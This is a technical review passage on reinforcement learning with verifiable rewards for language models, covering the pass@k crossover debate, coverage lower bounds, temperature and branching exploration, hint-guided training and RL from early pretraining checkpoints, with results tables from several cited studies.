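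The first premise follows from how policy gradients work, and the second is arithmetic. *Guided-RLVR* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a set of responses has total probability $p$, a group of $G$ samples includes one of them with probability at most $Gp$. Even a thousand groups of 10 together have at most a 1% chance of including a one-in-a-million solution, if its probability stays the same.

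The third premise is the doubtful one, but a calculation in *Experience is the Best Teacher* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) supports it for a single choice of token. When the policy samples a token with probability $\pi$ and advantage $A$, the gradient for that token's logit is $(1-\pi)A$, and for any other token $v$ it is $-\pi(v)A$. If the sampled token has probability 0.6 and advantage −1, an alternative with probability 0.3 gets a positive gradient of 0.3, while one with probability 0.001 gets only 0.001. Failures therefore mostly raise the logits of alternatives that the policy already favours.

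A network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so it can learn the parts of a solution separately. Suppose a hard problem takes five steps and the policy gets each step right 10% of the time, so it solves the problem once in 100,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the policy will solve the hard problem 59% of the time, even if no batch contained a solution to it.

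### Where starting models overtake trained ones

Researchers usually test the argument with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts solves a problem. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, its pass@k on that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$. Papers report the average over all problems. As $k$ grows, this average approaches the share of problems that the model can solve at all.

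In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards. The trained models solved more problems when $k$, the number of answers sampled per problem, was small, but the starting models solved more when $k$ was large. Yue and colleagues conclude that training made the models more likely to use reasoning paths they already had, but narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

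Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR*, found the same crossover with a 7-billion-parameter model. They trained it with GRPO on 7,500 mathematics problems, without a KL penalty, and averaged the results over six benchmarks:

| Attempts per problem ($k$) | 1 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.8% | 51.0% | 57.3% | 63.0% | 72.2% |
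| After GRPO | 38.3% | 53.9% | 58.1% | 61.8% | 67.8% |

Training raised single-attempt accuracy by more than 10 points but lowered pass@128, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 128 attempts, by more than 4. This can happen whenever training improves performance on some problems at the expense of others. For example, if the success rate on one problem rises from 30% to 90% while the rate on another falls from 2% to zero, average accuracy rises from 16% to 45%, but average pass@128 falls from 96% to 50%.

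### Lucky guesses

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues argue in *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) that pass@k counts lucky guesses as ability when $k$ is large. One of their test sets, on probability, has only 30 different answers. A model guessing among them at random would be right at least once in 128 attempts on 98.7% of the problems. Their starting model reached 100% with 8,192 attempts.

One proposed metric, Cover@$\tau$, is the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction $\tau$ of its attempts. Suppose model A solves every problem half the time, while model B solves half the problems every time and the rest never. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. Pass@10 is 99.9% for A and still 50% for B, but Cover@0.8 is zero for A and 50% for B, which reverses the ranking.

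Writing $G(\tau)$ for Cover@$\tau$, they show that pass@k is a weighted average of it:

$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\, G(\tau)\, d\tau$$

At $k = 256$, half of the weight is on success rates below 0.27%, so pass@256 says very little about reliability.

On test problems that differed from the training problems, the 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 14.9% of problems in at least a fifth of attempts, compared with 22.7% after GRPO. The share solved in at least four fifths of attempts was 1.1% before GRPO and 12.0% after. On the probability problems, the starting model did well when the required success rate was below 1%, but its score had dropped sharply by the time the required rate reached 2.5%.

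These results show that training improves reliability, which Yue and colleagues don't dispute. The results don't show whether the model loses rare but genuine solutions during training. A sound derivation that the model finds once in 200 attempts falls below a 2.5% threshold, just as a guess does, even though the model could have learned from it in training with large groups.

Guessing could matter even on tests with many possible answers. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. A model that gives more varied answers may gain more from guessing. The clearest way to tell whether guessing matters is to check the reasoning. CoT-Pass@k, a 2025 measure that Dragoi and colleagues describe, requires both the reasoning and the answer to be right. Yue and colleagues also read some of the responses to hard problems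 and found valid derivations for most of those problems, so guessing can't explain the whole crossover.

With a learned reward, the natural counterpart of pass@k is the highest score among $k$ responses. Responses that the reward model overrates would inflate this score, much as lucky guesses inflate pass@k.

### Longer training, larger models and longer responses

Short training runs may understate what reinforcement learning can find. ProRL, the long-training method that resets its reference policy, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 updates on mathematics, code, science questions and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model had failed in every attempt. Gains tended to be largest where the starting model was weakest, and pass@k at large $k$ did not improve on some mathematics tests.

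The starting model may still have had a small chance of solving the puzzles it failed every time. Raising a chance of one in 1,000 to near certainty would literally be amplification, but it would also give people solutions they would rarely have got from the starting model. Part of the dispute is therefore about what "amplification" means.

Results also vary with the model and the length limit. Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2026), in *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy*, trained two sizes of Qwen3 with DAPO, the GRPO variant that discards groups with tied rewards. They tested the models on 120 recent competition problems with a limit of 4,096 tokens per response:

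| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 | Responses cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, before training | 8.0% | 25.6% | 51.2% | 8.5% |
| 1.7 billion, after training | 10.4% | 27.1% | 48.3% | 0.6% |
| 4 billion, before training | 14.4% | 36.7% | 63.3% | 21.6% |
| 4 billion, after training | 22.9% | 45.2% | 64.2% | 1.2% |

Only the smaller model shows the crossover. Both differences at $k = 256$ are small, though, at three or four problems for the smaller model and one for the larger, and each trained model is a single checkpoint.

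The last column complicates the comparison because a response that reaches the limit before giving its answer counts as wrong. Part of what the 4-billion-parameter model learned was therefore to finish in time. How much this affected pass@256 depends on which responses were cut off. If the limit cut off 21.6% of the responses to every problem, a success rate of 5% would fall to 3.9%, and pass@256 would barely change. But hard problems often need long solutions, so the limit could cut off almost every correct attempt at them.

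Dilkes and colleagues conclude that the length limit was the main constraint on the larger model. They did not test that model with a longer limit, which might have let the untrained version solve more problems than the trained one. The 4-billion-parameter result is therefore weak evidence that training preserves rare solutions.

### When coverage is provably necessary

Suppose one of $K$ responses earns a reward of 1, the others earn 0, and nothing in their text shows which one earns the 1. Each failure rules out only one response, so any algorithm has to try about half of them on average. Real tasks have more structure, which a good algorithm could use to search faster.

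Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study how much such structure helps. They use softmax linear policies, the same class as in Huang and colleagues' guarantee, and assume the algorithm can access the starting model only by sampling from it. They prove that an algorithm can learn from little feedback without good coverage, but that poor coverage sets a lower limit on the running time of every algorithm in this framework.

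Learning a reward function can take far fewer samples than finding a response that maximizes it. If the reward is a weighted sum of 20 known features, a few dozen well-chosen responses with scores could be enough to work out the weights. The weights determine which features the best response has, but the algorithm would still need to find a text with those features. If the starting model writes such a text once in a billion samples and sampling is the only way to find one, the search takes about a billion samples.

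The paper also gives an algorithm that uses extra sampling from the starting model to narrow the search and is efficient whenever coverage is good. Methods that change only the training and always output a policy of the same linear form can't achieve a similar guarantee in polynomial time.

With further assumptions about what the model can represent, coverage of individual tokens can replace coverage of whole responses. Suppose a solution takes 100 steps and the policy has a 10% chance of choosing correctly at each one. An algorithm that could tell after each step whether it was still on track would need about 1,000 single-step attempts, whereas sampling whole responses until one was correct would take about $10^{100}$ responses.

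These are worst-case results for a simplified class of models, and they don't show that current training runs are near the limit. They also don't cover outside help, such as a hint or text from another model, because such help changes which responses the algorithm can sample.

### Random variation and the HealthBench test

The simplest way to get more varied samples is to raise the temperature $T$. Sampling at temperature $T$ takes each next-token probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Raising $T$ adds no computation per token, but like an entropy bonus, it also makes useless tokens more likely.

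Suppose one sensible token has a probability of 99.9%, and 100,000 useless ones share the remaining 0.1% equally. At a temperature of 1.2, the useless tokens' share rises to 2.1%, and at 1.5 it rises to 32%. Even at 1.2, a response with 100 such choices has an 88% chance of containing at least one useless token. Software can exclude the least likely tokens, but this also excludes rare useful ones. More random sampling did not help in Razin and colleagues' NarrativeQA tests.

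Adding variety only where the policy is uncertain, by branching at uncertain tokens, had a lower pass rate than plain sampling in a test by Zhang and colleagues. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model the same number of attempts with each of three methods on 500 questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark that grades answers against checklists. The best of the three methods had the model revise a failed answer, with that answer and the criteria it had missed in the prompt.

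The revision method had an advantage because its hints showed the model what the grader would reward. The comparison of branching with plain sampling is fairer. Zhang and colleagues attribute branching's poor result to the large vocabulary, which makes searching token by token inefficient with few attempts. Many alternative tokens also change only the wording.

Positions where the model is uncertain can still be good places to intervene. Jiang and colleagues mix in a stronger model's next-token probabilities at these positions. Yang and colleagues use a small trained network to make a word such as "However" or "Since" more likely at uncertain sentence boundaries. In training on mathematics and code, their method beat the strongest competing method by 1.1 to 2.8 points on average. The quality of the alternative continuation therefore seems to matter more than the choice of where to branch.

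### Hints and borrowed text

Guided sampling makes good responses easier to find, but the policy must later produce them without guidance. Suppose a hint raises the probability of a good response from 0.1% to 5%. The policy then needs about 20 attempts to find it instead of 1,000. But to train the policy without the hint, the response must be given an importance weight of 0.02, the ratio of its probability without the hint to its probability with it. The weighted update would be less noisy, but on average it would be just as small as before.

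Most of these methods therefore avoid the full correction. Some train the policy with the hint in the prompt and rely on shared parameters to transfer the skill to prompts without the hint. Others also train it to write the successful responses without the hint. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) does both, using keywords such as "generating functions" as hints.

The table compares each method with ordinary reinforcement learning. All the test results are without the help used in training.

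| Help during training | Extra cost | Result, with ordinary training in brackets |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions (Dilkes and colleagues) | 35% more GPU time per step | 1.7 billion parameters: 25.6% (24.4%); 4 billion: 34.5% (36.1%) |
| Strategy keywords (Lee and colleagues) | 44% more computation for the same number of responses | 48.9% (45.4%) |
| Criteria missed by a past attempt (Zhang and colleagues) | A checklist for every prompt and a judge model | HealthBench, 7 billion parameters: 34.3% (30.5%) |
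| Expert tokens at uncertain points (Jiang and colleagues) | A stronger model with the same vocabulary, running during generation | 7 billion parameters: 46.7% (42.8%) |
| Openings from a weaker model (Shen and colleagues) | Generating the openings once with a 2-billion-parameter model | Pass@1: 39.0% (38.3%); pass@128: 70.7% (67.8%) |

Dilkes and colleagues use five general instructions, such as working backwards from the result or looking for symmetry. In each group of eight responses, five are generated with one instruction each and three with none. The policy also learns to imitate the correct responses when the instruction is removed from the prompt. In a single run that imitated the incorrect responses too, final accuracy was 12.9% lower than with ordinary training.

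The gain in single-attempt accuracy remained when the instructions were removed, but the solutions became less varied. The trained 1.7-billion-parameter model's pass@256 was 50.8% with the instructions and 47.5% without them, which is slightly below the result of ordinary training.

A test before training indicated where the method would help. Instructions raised the smaller model's pass@256 from 51.2% to 54.4% but lowered the larger model's from 63.3% to 55.8%. The test requires only sampling, but two models are too few to show that it works in general.

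Lee and colleagues asked another model for two strategy keywords per problem, without requiring it to solve the problem. They used a keyword for half of the responses on average. With 8 responses per prompt, their 4-billion-parameter model scored 48.9%, matching the 48.7% from GRPO with 32 responses, while using a fifth of the tokens and about a third of the training computation.

The size of this saving is uncertain because GRPO with 64 responses scored only 45.1%, which suggests an unstable baseline, and the listed settings give a single random seed. Randomly chosen keywords worked better than those ranked best in advance, which fits the idea that the benefit came from variety rather than from finding the best hint.

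Zhang and colleagues' training method has the policy revise its highest-scoring failures, then adds the best revision to the group. When training on that revision, it keeps the hint used for the revision in the prompt. Leaving the hint out had mixed results. On a writing test, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 66.2% without the hint, 85.3% with it, and 83.9% after ordinary training. On HealthBench, leaving the hint out improved a 3-billion-parameter model's score from 17.8% to 23.9%.

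This experiment is the closest of the five to RLHF because a judge model gives graded scores on open-ended tasks. The same judge did all the checklist grading in the experiments, so some of the HealthBench gain may reflect its particular biases. But scores also rose from 77.3% to 82.4% on IFEval, where a program can check whether a response followed the instructions, so those biases don't explain all of the improvement.

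In Jiang and colleagues' method, the expert's influence at each token grows with the policy's uncertainty, and the weight on these mixed responses shrinks over the run. They also tried adding complete expert solutions to the training groups, which gave the 7-billion-parameter model no gain on average, while giving it the first half of each solution added 1.3 points. For a weaker 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the half-solutions reduced the average from 20.6% to 19.0%, whereas expert tokens raised it to 23.8%. A policy may benefit more from small corrections to its own attempts than from solutions it can't continue.

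Shen and colleagues gave the policy openings from a smaller, weaker model on 20% of prompts. Another model graded a sample of these openings and rated most of them as wrong or giving no real guidance. Training with them still recovered about two thirds of the pass@128 that ordinary training had lost. Openings from Qwen models, the policy's own family, were better but helped less, with pass@128 between 67.2% and 68.8%. Unfamiliar openings probably help more because they push the policy away from its usual approach.

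The result depends on the share of prompts given openings. When Shen and colleagues used openings on half of the prompts instead of a fifth, pass@128 was 67.9%, almost the same as with ordinary training.

### Reinforcement learning from early checkpoints

If the starting model's coverage matters, reinforcement learning should work poorly from early pre-training checkpoints and better from later ones. Bansal and colleagues tested this by pre-training a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and running GRPO from checkpoints saved along the way. They rewarded correct answers and gave a small reward for the right format.

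Reinforcement learning worked surprisingly early in pre-training. The model had trained on 4 billion tokens, while a common rule of thumb calls for roughly 20 billion for a model of its size. At that point it solved about 2% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K on the first attempt, and reinforcement learning raised this to about 18%.

Before 10 billion tokens, however, success depended on the random seed. Some runs hardly improved, and the headline results show only the successful ones. In one comparison, a good and a bad run had nearly identical training rewards, but the bad run barely improved on the test and its pass@32 fell, so a rising training reward was not enough to show that the policy had learned to solve new problems.

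From 10 billion tokens onward, direct reinforcement learning matched the usual sequence of fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, when fine-tuning used one solution per problem. Fine-tuning alone on about 23 solutions per problem gave better pass@8 and pass@32 than direct reinforcement learning, so varied demonstrations can supply approaches that a policy rarely finds by itself.

On the harder MATH problems, direct reinforcement learning helped but did worse than the usual training sequence. A 4-billion-parameter model started out better than the smaller model but didn't gain more from reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics-heavy text to the smaller model's pre-training substantially increased its gain. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning tended to have a higher pass@k afterwards. This fits the theory but doesn't establish a minimum coverage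 below which training fails.

These experiments are also relevant to the pass@k dispute. Direct reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K, while reinforcement learning after fine-tuning raised pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning narrows exploration. But they tested only up to $k = 32$, and a crossover could appear at larger $k$. Shen and colleagues also started directly from a pretrained model and still lost coverage at $k = 128$, so a separate fine-tuning stage can't be the only cause.

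Bansal and colleagues also trained on both kinds of signal at once. At each step, they averaged an update computed from the policy's own responses with one computed from written solutions. Among the methods that used one written solution per problem, the combined method had the highest pass@32 at every checkpoint they tested, but its pass@1 was lower than that of direct reinforcement learning or fine-tuning alone.
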